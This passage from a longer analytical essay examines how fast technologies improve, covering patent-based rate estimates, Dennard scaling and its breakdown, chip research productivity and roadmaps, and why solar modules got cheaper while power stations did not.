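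The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster, by 57% a year, so a dollar bought 132% more sequencing each year. That is nearly four times the 34% in the table, which comes from seven data points spread over 34 years. Both figures may be right, because they cover different periods.

Technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily. In Farmer and Lafond's data, year-to-year fluctuations grow almost in proportion to the improvement rate. For DNA sequencing, the typical fluctuation was about as large as the average yearly fall in cost. Progress that looks smooth over decades may therefore include years with no progress, followed by years with twice the usual amount.

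### Predicting rates from patents

Measuring a technology's rate of improvement takes many years of performance data, which hardly anyone has collected in large fields such as software and clinical medicine. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) tried to fill this gap by predicting rates from patents.

Singh and colleagues first sorted patents into domains. The US patent office files each patent under both its own classes and an international system, and patents that share a class in both systems tend to concern the same function and the same kind of knowledge. Benson and Magee had earlier used this overlap to identify milling machine patents, which fall in both US class 409 and international class B23C. Singh and colleagues extended the method to the whole system and obtained 1,757 domains, which hold 97% of US patents granted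 between 1976 and 2015.

The researchers next used the network formed by patents' citations to earlier patents. A patent is central if many chains of citations run through it. A patent's raw centrality score depends partly on its age and on how many citations it makes and receives, so the researchers compared each score with those from 1,000 randomly rewired versions of the network. They then ranked each patent against others filed in the same year. For each domain, they averaged the centrality of the patents that the domain's patents cite.

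Finally, they used the relation between centrality and improvement rate in the 30 domains with measured rates to predict the rates for all the others. Patents in those 30 domains make up less than 15% of the US total.

Singh and colleagues give a plausible rationale for the method in a passage quoted in Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021). They suggest that a domain citing central patents may benefit more from advances made elsewhere. Patent counts alone predict improvement rates poorly. An earlier predictor from Benson and Magee, based on how often other patents cite a domain's patents within three years, had a correlation of 0.76 with the measured rates, which leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained.

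The predicted rates run from 1.9% a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8%, for network management in client-server software. More than 60% of the 1,757 domains have a predicted rate below 12.5%, and 83% are below 25%. Only 201 are predicted to improve faster than chips. The average is 19%, according to the newspaper report that Supply Side Liberal discusses. A small number of very fast domains pull it up, and the 20 fastest are all in software.

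Secondary accounts give other figures for the top of the range. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, gives 288.8%, apparently a copying error for 228.8%. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* describes the version published in 2021, in which rates range from 2% to 216% and the fastest domain is a different one, concerned with exchanging information over several channels. The same article gives the rate for chips as both 36.5% and 42%. The first is probably a k and the second an ordinary percentage, since both would then correspond to doubling about every two years. The share of slow domains is similarly large in every account, but the fastest domain and its rate depend on the version.

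How good are the predictions? Triulzi and Magee list predicted and measured rates side by side for the 30 domains, as values of k:

| Domain | Measured k | Predicted k |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 0.432 | 0.454 |
| Processor chips | 0.363 | 0.436 |
| Electronic computing | 0.330 | 1.020 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.293 | 0.124 |
| Airliners | 0.122 | 0.059 |
| Solar modules | 0.095 | 0.161 |
| Combustion engines | 0.057 | 0.124 |
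| Hybrid corn | 0.012 | 0.048 |

The method is fairly good at separating fast domains from slow ones. Eight of the ten domains with the highest measured rates are also among the ten with the highest predicted rates. It is much worse at predicting the rate itself. In nine of the 30 domains the prediction is wrong by more than a factor of two, and for electronic computing it is three times too high. The method also puts airliners and combustion engines in the wrong order. The researchers calibrated the method on these same domains, so errors elsewhere could well be larger.

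The highest predictions are the least reliable. If 228.8% is a k, performance grows almost tenfold every year, or more than eight billion-fold in a decade. The fastest measured domain has a k of 0.65, or 65%, so the prediction is far outside the range of the calibration data, and the field has few performance measures to check it against. It is safer to read the list of fastest domains as a sign that software patents cite very central patents. Singh and his co-authors have since founded a company to develop the system and applied for a patent on it, so they have an interest in its success.

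### Which technologies have records

Like the 62 cost records that Nagy and colleagues collected, the data in these studies probably over-represent successful products. Magee's group looked for long series from credible sources, and Farmer and Lafond chose theirs mainly by availability, so neither dataset is a random sample of technologies.

The patent predictions are rough, but they give some idea of the bias. Of the 30 measured domains, 12 (40%) have a k above 0.25, compared with a predicted 17% of all 1,757 domains. Unless the predictions are systematically too low for fast technologies, the measured group overrepresents them by more than a factor of two, and the median of 16% a year is too high for technology as a whole.

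Some researchers also remove the technologies that failed to improve. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 because their costs showed no statistically significant fall. Among these were crude oil, petrol, cane sugar, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Dropping them made sense for a study of how to forecast improvement, but it means that the remaining 53 cannot show how common improvement is. The full 66 are better evidence, and about a fifth of them failed the test. (Failing it does not prove stagnation. Brazilian ethanol became about 5% cheaper a year over 25 years, but so unevenly that it failed too.)

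Of the 53 products in this collection, 39 are chemicals or metals, many of them from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. A finding that holds for "most technologies" here is therefore largely about the post-war chemical industry.

Fitting curves only to record-breaking values also adds bias, because a series of records can never fall, even if the typical product gets worse. Koh and Magee follow each function across many devices, so the series moves to a new device once the old one stalls. The belts, ropes and shafts that carried mechanical power improved by 0.7% a year, but they hardly affect the curve for moving energy, because electric lines took over. A function can therefore improve steadily even if most of the products that ever performed it stagnated.

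It is also hard to tell whether slowly improving technologies improved exponentially at all. If a measure rises by 3% a year for 20 years, it reaches 1.81 times its starting value. Halfway through, it is only about 4% below a straight line drawn between the two ends on a chart with linear scales, a gap that ordinary measurement errors would hide. At 40% a year, the straight line would be 14 times the actual value at the same point. In Koh and Magee's fits for energy stored per kilogram, an exponential accounts for 94% of the variation and a straight line for 67%. For engine power per dollar, the figures are 74% and 64%, a small difference.

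After inflation, the price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, and Farmer and Lafond report no long-term trend. Although coal itself is a fuel dug out of the ground, mining it involves technology, and a collection that leaves out such cases will make improvement look more universal than it is.

The records support the claim that exponential improvement is common among the technologies people have measured, not just in electronics, but they don't show that every technology improves exponentially at its own rate. Supply Side Liberal proposes choosing patent domains at random and measuring how fast each one improved. Such a study would reduce the bias towards well-recorded successes, though it would still miss improvements that people don't patent.

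## Explaining why chips improved for so long

Physics allowed chips to keep improving quickly for decades, but achieving this took engineering, a growing research budget and considerable coordination between companies.

### A switch can shrink

A transistor in a processor is a switch that either passes a current or blocks it, and the rest of the circuit only has to distinguish the two states. Brooks compares the signal to a pile of sand on a table. You can keep removing half the sand, and anyone can still see whether a pile is there, until only one grain remains. The signal can shrink in the same way without losing information. Engines and batteries supply energy, so halving an engine's output or a battery's charge halves the useful work it can do.

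Moore noticed in 1965 that this difference also exists within electronics. Some parts, such as the capacitors and inductors that tune a radio, work by storing energy in a volume. He expected them to stay relatively large while the switches around them shrank, and inductors still take up far more room on a chip than transistors do. This is better evidence for the physical explanation than any comparison between chips and engines, because the same industry makes inductors and transistors with much the same tools.

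### Dennard scaling

Packing more switches onto a chip would have helped little if each one had kept producing as much heat as before. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out how to avoid this in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. In the transistors they studied, the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls the current through a channel between two others. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel.

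In the method now known as Dennard scaling, engineers divide the transistor's voltages and all its dimensions, including the thickness of the insulation, by the same factor. They multiply the concentration of impurities in the silicon by that factor. The electric field inside the transistor depends on voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and the small transistor behaves like the large one.

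According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the factor from one generation of chips to the next was typically 1.4, close to the square root of 2. Length and width both shrink by 1.4, so a transistor takes up half the area and twice as many fit on a chip. The current I, the voltage V and the capacitance C (the charge needed to raise the voltage by one volt) all fall by 1.4 as well. This gives

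switching delay ∝ C · V / I = 1/1.4

power per transistor = V · I = 1/2

power per unit of area = 2 × 1/2 = 1

With each shrink, a transistor switches 1.4 times as fast on half the power. The energy of a single switch is proportional to C · V², and the capacitance C and voltage V each fall by a factor of 1.4, so the energy falls by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.8. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip runs no hotter. After ten shrinks, the same area of silicon holds 1,024 times as many transistors, each 32 times as fast, and uses the same power.

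Dennard and colleagues tested the method by building transistors with insulation 100 and 20 nanometres thick, a factor of five apart. The electrical curves of the two nearly coincided once they had rescaled the voltages and currents by five. The match was closer than they could fully explain. Other measurements showed that the extra impurities slowed the current carriers by about 10%.

Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) calls Dennard scaling necessary but not sufficient for Moore's law. Without it, chips with ever more transistors would eventually have overheated, but manufacturers also needed machines that could print those transistors.

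Real processors never followed the rule exactly. Until the mid-1980s most of them used circuits that drew power all the time, and one Hewlett-Packard processor reached 7 watts, then a very high figure. Designers moved to CMOS, a circuit style that draws power almost only while a signal is changing. A typical circuit changes state about 1% of the time, so the National Research Council estimates that CMOS cut power use by a factor of more than 30.

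Designers then used much of this saving to make chips faster. They divided each instruction into shorter steps, which let them raise clock speeds faster than the transistors alone allowed, and they made processors work on several instructions at once. Performance on standard tests grew by more than 50% a year for 16 years. Dennard scaling, with one shrink every two years, makes a transistor only 19% faster each year. The remaining gain, about 26% a year, must have come from better designs, many of which used the extra transistors, and chips grew hotter as a result.

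### Why Dennard scaling failed

The 1974 paper had already identified the weak point, which is that a transistor never switches off completely. When the gate voltage drops below the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on, the current falls exponentially. How steeply it falls depends on temperature and hardly at all on the transistor's size. At room temperature, the gate voltage has to drop by at least 60 millivolts to cut the current tenfold.

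This did little harm while thresholds were high. The conventional transistor in the 1974 experiments had a threshold of about 2 volts, which left room for the current to fall tenfold many times between on and off. Each shrink used up part of that margin. Shrinking by another factor of 1.4 lowers a threshold of 0.4 volts to 0.28 volts. That removes up to two of the remaining tenfold drops, so a transistor that should be off leaks up to 100 times as much current.

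By the mid-2000s, transistors leaked too much current for designers to keep lowering the threshold voltage, which also slowed the fall in supply voltage (Horowitz 2014). Processors had meanwhile reached the limit of affordable cooling. Horowitz, an engineer at Stanford, puts this limit at around 100 watts for a computer quiet enough for an office, and the National Research Council gives 130 watts as the physical limit for cooling with air.

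The table compares shrinking transistor dimensions by a factor of 1.4 under Dennard scaling with the same shrink when the voltage cannot fall and designers keep the clock speed unchanged.

| Effect of one shrink | Voltage falls by 1.4 | Voltage and clock speed stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | unchanged |
| Energy per switch | ÷ 2.8 | ÷ 1.4 |
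| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Power per unit of area | unchanged | × 1.4 |

The chip in the right-hand column produces 40% more heat per unit of area, although it runs no faster. The calculation agrees well with experience. A speaker quoted by the supercomputing news site insideHPC said that each generation used to improve performance per watt by a factor of 2.8, but that the gain had dropped to about 1.3.

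### More cores and specialised chips

Designers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. The power a core uses is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, and a slower core can run at a lower voltage. Cutting speed and voltage by 20% each reduces power to about 51% of its original level (0.8³). Two such cores use about as much power as one at full speed and can do up to 1.6 times as much work.

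They do so only if the program divides into parts that can run at the same time. If 10% of a program's running time consists of steps that have to follow one another, eight cores make it 4.7 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. (Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.)

Specialisation also saves energy because a chip built for one kind of calculation can perform thousands of operations for each instruction. A general-purpose processor spends much of its energy fetching and decoding instructions and moving data. In 2011 the National Research Council considered specialisation promising but warned that designing a separate chip for every purpose would cost too much without better design tools. Graphics and AI chips have markets large enough to cover their design costs.

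### The engineering

Dennard scaling explains why adding transistors did not overheat a chip. Engineers had four ways to fit more of them on: larger chips, finer lines, cleverer layouts, and new materials or kinds of circuit.

Larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. Suppose defects land at random, one per square centimetre on average. Then exp(−1), or 37%, of one-square-centimetre chips have no defects, but only 14% of chips twice as large have none. If the manufacturer halves the density of defects, 37% of the larger chips work. Moore saw no physical barrier to perfect yields and wrote, "Only the engineering effort is needed." Finer lines make high yields harder to achieve, because a smaller flaw can ruin a smaller component. By Brooks's calculation, each doubling of component density required equipment that could work to dimensions 29% smaller, with better alignment and purer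 gases.

By 1975, cleverer layouts had contributed more than either of these, but Moore expected that source of progress to run out. He thought a new type of memory, the charge-coupled device, would keep chips doubling every year until about 1980. But background radiation corrupted the data in these devices and they failed as products. The slower rate, which Moore had predicted correctly, began almost immediately instead of around 1980.

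New kinds of circuit, such as CMOS, kept chips improving when older kinds reached their limits. At least 11 families of logic circuit competed in the 1970s, and most had some flaw that ruled them out above a certain complexity. Steady refinements also let chipmakers keep printing circuits with light for longer than many engineers expected. In the late 1970s, many thought the method would stop working by the mid-1980s, and some companies developed expensive alternatives.

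Chip density grew less regularly than its reputation suggests. In a curve fitted to 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, density grows 38% a year, doubling about every 26 months, but the curve leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained. Moore's 1975 graph contains no chips from 1965 to 1968 because, he later explained, hardly any product of those years had come close to the limit of what manufacturers could make. His curve therefore tracks the most complex chips that made commercial sense, and an average of all chips on sale would have been less regular.

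Performance depended on more than the number of transistors. Intel's 486 processor ran 20 million instructions per second in 1989. A version released in 1991 ran 41 million with the same number of transistors.

This breakdown shows where the gains came from, but not why they added up to a fairly steady rate for so long. Each source of progress ran into obstacles at different times. One explanation is that companies spent more and more on overcoming these obstacles.

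### Eighteen times the researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Nobody has a count of everyone who worked on the problem, so the economists started from research spending. They added up the research budgets of Intel, Texas Instruments, Motorola and more than two dozen other chip companies and equipment makers. For companies with many other products, they counted only a share, based on patents. They then divided each year's total by the average pay of highly educated workers:

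effective researchers = research spending / yearly pay of a skilled worker

The measure expresses the industry's whole budget as the number of such workers it could have hired. In a year when they earn $100,000 each, spending of $10 billion counts as 100,000 effective researchers, and a $50 million laboratory machine counts as 500 of them.

The economists calculated research productivity by dividing the improvement rate by the number of effective researchers. They assumed a constant improvement rate of 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. The number of effective researchers increased 18-fold over those 43 years, or about 7% a year, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, halving roughly every ten years.

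The figure probably overstates the change. Chip companies also pay people to design new products, write software and improve reliability, and little of that work makes transistors smaller. After the mid-2000s, much of it went into saving energy, which density does not measure. The early total may also be too low, because universities, the armed forces and telephone companies paid for some of the first research on chips.

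The measure of research effort counts the researchers companies employed, which may be more than the task required. Companies developing the same generation of chips solve many of the same problems separately. They also had more to spend because sales were growing. Taken literally, the formula implies that density would have grown by only about 2% a year in 2014 if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level. No one can observe what would have happened, and a smaller but better-coordinated effort might have produced much faster growth than that.

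A more basic objection is to measuring progress in percentages. The first commercial microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, so doubling that number meant adding another 2,300. By 2014, a doubling meant adding billions. Measured as transistors added per researcher, productivity rose enormously. Bloom and colleagues use percentages because theories of economic growth do, and a doubling matters more to most buyers than a fixed number of added transistors. Still, the claim that ideas are getting harder to find depends partly on this choice.

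These objections cast more doubt on the size of the increase in research than on whether it happened. If half of the increase came from unrelated work and half of the remainder from duplication, each doubling would still take 4.5 times as much research as before. Chips kept improving because cheaper computing brought in new customers, whose money paid for the next round of research, not simply because time passed. This cycle could continue only while the market kept growing.

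### Schedules and competition

The steady pace also helped because companies could plan around it. Memory makers usually introduced chips with four times the capacity of the last, going from 16K to 64K to 256K, where K stands for 1,024 bits. Brooks points out that they all knew when customers would expect the next step, and so when to have samples ready. Computer makers could design a machine two years ahead, confident that the memory, disks and processors would be available. Suppliers of factory equipment also benefited from the shared timing, since a machine that can print finer lines is of little use until the other steps in the process can handle them.

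The industry later wrote the schedule down in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which set out what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve and when. That roadmap has ended, and the technology writer 大原 (2026), in *FinFETを超えるGAA構造の威力！ Samsung推進のMBCFETが実現する高性能チップの未来*, describes a roadmap from imec, a Belgian research centre, as having taken over its role. An official successor exists, but it publishes slowly and few people consult it.

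Because of this history, some writers call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. If every company believes its rivals will double density in two years, each invests enough to keep up, and density doubles on that schedule.

The strongest evidence that competition held the chip industry to its expected pace comes from the memory market around 1980. From 1976 to 1979, the Japanese government brought five electronics companies into joint research and paid 40% of the cost. For the 64K generation of memory chips, the Japanese companies improved their existing designs. Most American companies tried to introduce techniques meant for the next generation, ran into problems and came to market almost two years late. In earlier years, so many delays would have held back the whole generation, but this time the Japanese chips arrived on schedule, and by 1983 Japan had three-quarters of the world market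 for 64K chips. Companies lost sales if they fell behind or if they took expensive risks to get ahead.

The trend seems to have begun before people planned around it, which suggests that expectations did not cause all of it. Density had already been growing exponentially for well over a decade when Moore revised his forecast in 1975, and he later said he did not think anyone was planning a business around it at the time. The cost of computing began falling rapidly even earlier, in the 1940s.

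Widespread commitment to a target does not guarantee progress. The chip industry had strong reasons to keep lowering voltages after the mid-2000s but could not do so. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026) describes a smaller example. Rapidus, a government-backed Japanese chip maker, plans to mass-produce advanced chips in 2027, but it has reportedly missed its summer 2026 target for demonstrating a working block of the memory that processors use. One young company's difficulties prove little about a whole industry, but they show that a target date and public money are not enough to ensure progress.

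It is hard to tell whether a roadmap caused progress or only forecast it well, because planners revise their dates when they learn that a step is harder or easier than they thought. The best evidence would be a roadmap that changed for reasons unrelated to technical difficulty. If the pace of progress changed with it, expectations would have mattered. Shared expectations probably explain why progress was so regular, and why so many companies moved together, better than they explain why the rate was 40% a year instead of 10%.

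### Chips in 2026

For most of Moore's law's history, shrinking transistors put more of them on each chip, lowered the cost of each transistor and improved performance, all at once. Shrinking them no longer brings all three gains together.

Density is still rising, but more slowly. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, reports that density increasingly depends on the size of cells, the small standard circuits from which designers build a processor. The distance between neighbouring transistors has almost stopped shrinking. According to 聯合新聞網's *0.3奈米技術 2038年實現…台積龍頭地位難撼動*, the roadmap, which imec drew up with the chip makers TSMC, Intel, Samsung and others, projects that this distance will stay at 42 nanometres after 2030.

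The table gives the planned dimensions. The cell height for A10 comes from a blog post, *Imecs Chip-Roadmap bis 2041*, so it is less certain than the rest. The last column assumes that the width of a typical cell, measured in transistor spacings, stays the same.

| Generation | Planned year | Transistor spacing | Cell height | Cells per unit of area (A10 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | in production | 48 nm | | |
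| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | | |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 1.5 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 2.1 |

On these figures, density doubles in roughly seven years, or improves by 10% to 11% a year. Under the two-year version of Moore's law, the rate would be 41%. The generation names suggest a much larger gain. A10 stands for 10 ångströms, or 1 nanometre, and A3 for 0.3 nanometres. If those were real dimensions, density would increase elevenfold between the two.

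Most of the planned gain depends on stacking. Chips need two complementary types of transistor, which now sit side by side. In a complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, one lies on top of the other. CFETs were due in 2033 on the mid-2026 roadmap. 凤凰网's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026) reports that imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, now expects commercial use in 2036. TSMC has built test circuits of about 1,000 such transistors, but no company has announced a date for mass production. Xataka's *Los chips de 0,3 nm tienen fecha definitiva* reports that the A3 generation has also slipped, from 2035 to 2038. Even 10% a year may therefore be optimistic, although engineers have been too pessimistic about such limits before.

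Phones already use a different kind of stacking. 凤凰网 reports that Huawei folds blocks of logic into layers, which raised the density of its Kirin 9050 Pro processor by 53.5%, to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. But density measured this way can rise without making transistors cheaper, because a manufacturer that joins two finished layers of silicon still has to pay for both.

Recent shrinks also bring smaller gains in speed and power. TSMC's A14 process, planned for production in 2028, is meant to run up to 15% faster than the company's first 2-nanometre process at the same power, or use up to 30% less power at the same speed, according to 聯合新聞網. Under Dennard scaling, one shrink made transistors 40% faster and halved their power at the same time.

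The cost per transistor depends on the price of a wafer, the disc of silicon on which manufacturers print many chips at once. Press reports estimate that TSMC charges roughly $10,000 for a wafer made with its 7-nanometre process and $30,000 for one made with its 2-nanometre process. At those prices, density has to more than triple for transistors to get cheaper. Smaller gains in density can offset only smaller price rises. TSMC's A13 process, planned for 2029, needs 6% less area than its A14 process for the same circuitry, so about 6.4% more fits on a wafer. If the wafer price rises by more than 6.4%, each transistor becomes more expensive.

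Performance per dollar has nevertheless kept rising quickly for AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared the combined computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 with the amount buyers spent on them. It estimates that performance per dollar rose by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles about every 1.7 years.

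Performance per dollar rose unevenly, by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then by roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. Part of the increase came from lower prices for existing chips. Nvidia's H100 offered 25% more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, because its estimated price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 while prices in general rose.

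Profit margins also affect comparisons between companies. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Google makes the chip for its own use, so Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's price includes a large margin. All the performance figures are theoretical peaks, and actual performance also depends on memory, networking and software.

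Over a longer period, performance has grown much faster than transistor counts. The GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of Nvidia's P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation. That is 37 times as much performance per dollar in nine years, or 49% a year. Nvidia lists 15.3 billion transistors for the P100 and 208 billion for the GB300's graphics processor, so transistors per dollar rose only about 2.5 times, or 11% a year. The remaining factor of 15 came from getting more calculation out of each transistor.

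Much of that factor comes from specialisation. The newer chip devotes large areas to multiplying tables of numbers, the main operation in AI, and can work with much shorter numbers. Epoch AI corrects for their length by counting a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. But a circuit that multiplies numbers half as long needs only about a quarter of the area, so shorter numbers raise the score even after the correction. This gain helps AI models that tolerate the lower precision, but not programs that need all 16 bits.

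## Explaining why solar panels kept getting cheaper and power stations did not

The cost per watt of solar panels fell by 96% between 1980 and 2012. Solar cells could not improve by shrinking, as transistors did, because their output depends on the area that catches the light. In the United States, coal-fired power stations stopped getting cheaper to build around 1970, and nuclear ones became much more expensive. Two factors might explain all these cases. One is how many parts of a design have to change together, and the other is how large a single unit is.

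### Parts that have to change together

An engineer who improves one part of a machine often has to change others. For example, a more powerful motor may need a stronger mount and a different controller. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a mathematical model of how such dependencies slow progress. It simplifies earlier models, the first of which treated improvement as shop-floor workers trying new methods at random.

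The model describes a technology as a set of parts, each with its own cost. (Steps in a production process also count as parts.) A change to any part affects d parts in all: itself and d − 1 others. Each attempt at improvement has four steps:

1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find the d parts that a change to it affects.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each of them.
4. Keep the new versions if together they cost less than the old ones. Otherwise, go back to the old ones.

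When d = 1, each part can change alone. If a new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a part that now costs 0.1 has a 10% chance of getting cheaper the next time an engineer tries to improve it. On average, a success halves both the part's cost and the chance that the next attempt will succeed. A single part's average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t), so it falls to 0.1 after 9 attempts and to 0.01 after 99.

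When d = 4 and each part costs 0.1, the combined cost is 0.4, and the chance that four new random costs add up to less is 0.4⁴/24, or about 1 in 940. Once the parts cost 0.05 each, the chance drops to 1 in 15,000. Successes also reduce the combined cost by less, an average of 20% compared with 50% for a part that can change alone.

After many attempts, cost follows a power law:

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

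Here γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. It equals 1 in the examples above. If γ were 2, the chance that a new version of a part cost less than 0.1 would be 1% instead of 10%. The table shows the effect of d when γ is 1. Its last column assumes that attempts grow in proportion to cumulative production.

| Parts that change together (d) | Attempts needed to halve the cost | Attempts needed to cut it to a tenth | Learning rate |
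|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 10 times as many | 50% |
| 2 | 4 times | 100 times | 29% |
| 3 | 8 times | 1,000 times | 21% |
| 4 | 16 times | 10,000 times | 16% |

The 20% learning rate of early aircraft assembly therefore corresponds to γd of about 3. Cost data give only the product γd, because three interdependent parts that are easy to improve would produce the same curve as independent parts that are three times as hard to improve.

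As with Wright's law, if the number of attempts grows exponentially, the cost falls by a constant percentage each year. If attempts grow by 20% a year, a technology with d = 1 gets about 17% cheaper each year, and one with d = 4 gets about 4.5% cheaper.

Having more parts lengthens the slow phase at the start but does not affect the long-run learning rate. A product with thousands of parts can therefore improve quickly if engineers can change a few of them at a time.

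In real designs, d differs from part to part. Suppose the mount and the controller can each change alone, but any change to the motor affects all three parts. The mount and controller soon become cheap, so the motor makes up most of the cost, and the whole machine then improves at the slow rate for d = 3. In general, a technology's design complexity is the d of its slowest-improving part, after allowing for every way that part can improve.

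Such bottlenecks also affect how steadily costs fall. In McNerney and colleagues' simulations of seven-part designs, a single bottleneck led to long periods without progress, followed by sudden large drops in cost. When four parts were equally slow to improve, their ups and downs averaged out and cost fell steadily.

The model is hard to test because nobody can measure γ separately. The measured value of d also depends on whether an engineer maps a car by whole systems, such as the fuel system, or by individual parts. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, used patents to estimate how strongly parts interact in different technologies. In an earlier version, *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (2016), they examined 27 of the domains whose improvement rates Magee's group had measured and found that domains with more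 interactions improved more slowly. Their measure includes unwanted side effects and conflicts between requirements as well as links between parts, so the finding supports the general idea better than the exact formula.

Two of the model's assumptions matter for the cases below. The first is that engineers search blindly, whereas real engineers know some physics and learn from earlier designs. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises models of this kind for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. The second assumption is that the cost of every part can fall towards zero, although real products need materials and sometimes fuel.

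### Small units and large ones

A typical solar factory in 2012 made about 9,000 modules a day. Its engineers could change a step in the process, measure the results and drop the change if it failed, all within weeks. A large power station takes years to build, so lessons from one may come too late for the next. *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies* (Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan, 2020) gives this as a reason to expect small, mass-produced technologies to improve faster. Companies that make them can also abandon a poor design without losing much.

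Small units also allow many more doublings in the number built. A million megawatts of generating capacity would take 1,000 power stations of 1,000 megawatts each, which is ten doublings from the first. The same capacity would take 2.5 billion solar panels of 400 watts each, or about 31 doublings. If every doubling cut the cost of a unit by 20%, the last power station would cost 11% as much as the first, while the last panel would cost 0.1% as much as the first panel.

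Sweerts and colleagues collected learning rates for 41 energy technologies. The average was 20% for those that use energy, such as appliances and vehicles, 14% for those that store it and 10% for those that supply it. Across the whole set, the learning rate fell by 1.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in unit size. That would make a difference of 9 points between a 1-kilowatt appliance and a 1,000-megawatt power station. But unit size accounted for only 22% of the variation in learning rates, so it is a poor guide to any single technology. (An IPCC figure that shows the same trend uses these 41 data points, so it is not independent confirmation.)

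*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) addresses one weakness in such comparisons. Learning rates for energy technologies usually measure how much cost falls with each doubling of total capacity, in megawatts. On this measure, one large turbine adds as much experience as two with half its capacity, and any savings from the larger size look like learning. Wilson and colleagues therefore also calculated rates per doubling in the number of units, after removing savings from larger units. Technologies with smaller units had higher learning rates on both measures, and unit size accounted for about a third of the variation in each.

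The main objection is that small technologies have other advantages, any of which could be the real cause of their faster learning. In the same study, cheaper units had far fewer parts and shorter lives. Unit cost, which rises closely with unit size, accounted for 77% of the variation in the number of parts and 80% of the variation in lifetime. A product that wears out after ten years gives its makers more chances to sell an improved version than one that lasts for fifty. Small products also suit standard designs and long production runs.

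The kind of technology could also explain part of the pattern. Most of the smallest units in the collection studied by Sweerts and colleagues use energy, and many of the largest supply it, so a trend across all 41 technologies is partly a comparison of refrigerators with power stations. Sweerts and colleagues list this among the reasons to doubt their result, along with differences in how the original studies calculated learning rates.

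Wilson and colleagues examined cost overruns in 350 electricity projects and found that they tended to increase with project size for hydroelectric, nuclear and fuel-burning plants, but to decrease for solar and wind farms. Even a large solar farm is made of small, identical units. Repeating a standard unit seems to matter more than keeping the whole project small. However, overruns measure how well builders predicted a cost, and a technology can have predictable costs without getting cheaper.

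A bigger power plant usually costs less per unit of output. According to Wilson and colleagues, larger plants account for almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970. So large technologies can get cheaper for decades, but only while engineers can keep making them larger.

### What made solar modules cheaper

In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018), Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik used engineering data to work out why solar modules became cheaper, which a general correlation cannot show. In 2015 dollars, a module cost $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012.

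Kavlak and colleagues began with a formula that calculates a module's cost from quantities such as the thickness of the silicon, the size of the factory and the module's efficiency, which is the share of sunlight it turns into electricity. They then had to divide the savings between these causes. Because the causes multiply one another, the saving from each depends on the order in which they changed. Efficiency rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001, which would have saved about $11 per watt at the 1980 cost if nothing else had changed, but only about $2.50 if it had come after every other improvement. Kavlak and colleagues assume that everything changed gradually together, which gives a saving of $5.96 per watt from efficiency.

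| Cause of the fall in cost | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon per module | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Fewer defective products | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

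The column for the whole period mostly describes the years before 2001, because $25 of the $28 fall came then. In percentage terms, cost fell by about 9% a year before 2001 and about 11% a year from then until 2012. Weighting each period by its percentage fall would raise the share of the fall attributed to larger factories from 11% to nearly 20%.

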